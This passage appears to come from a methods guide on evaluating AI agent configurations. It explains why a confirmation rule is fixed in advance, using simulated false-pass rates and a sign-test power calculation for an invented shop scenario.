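
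Setting the rule in advance matters because small decisions made afterwards can greatly change the result. In the project's simulations, a variant with no effect passed the rule at most 2% of the time when tasks varied in an ordinary way. If the analyst could drop the worst tasks after seeing the results, such a variant passed 32% of the time on the smaller task set and 41% on the larger one.

In the invented example, the team could write ten new scenarios for the confirmation before it sees the results of the eight combinations. It would run each scenario once with the chosen combination and once with no fixes, and accept the combination only if the sign test gives a p-value below 5%. If the agent without fixes fails every time, this requires at least six successes. A combination with a true success rate of 80% would then pass 97% of the time. One with a rate of 50% would pass only 38% of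 the time, so a team that would be satisfied with 50% needs more scenarios.

If the combination fails the test, the team can't adjust it and try again on the same ten scenarios as though they were new. *Contain, Conform, Compare* used its 128 tasks for two confirmations and disclosed that the third variant was built after the second variant's result was known. Its experiments used 479 of its 579 validated tasks in total. Someone also has to write every new scenario for the invented shop, so the team should run the confirmation only on a combination that it would be willing to launch.
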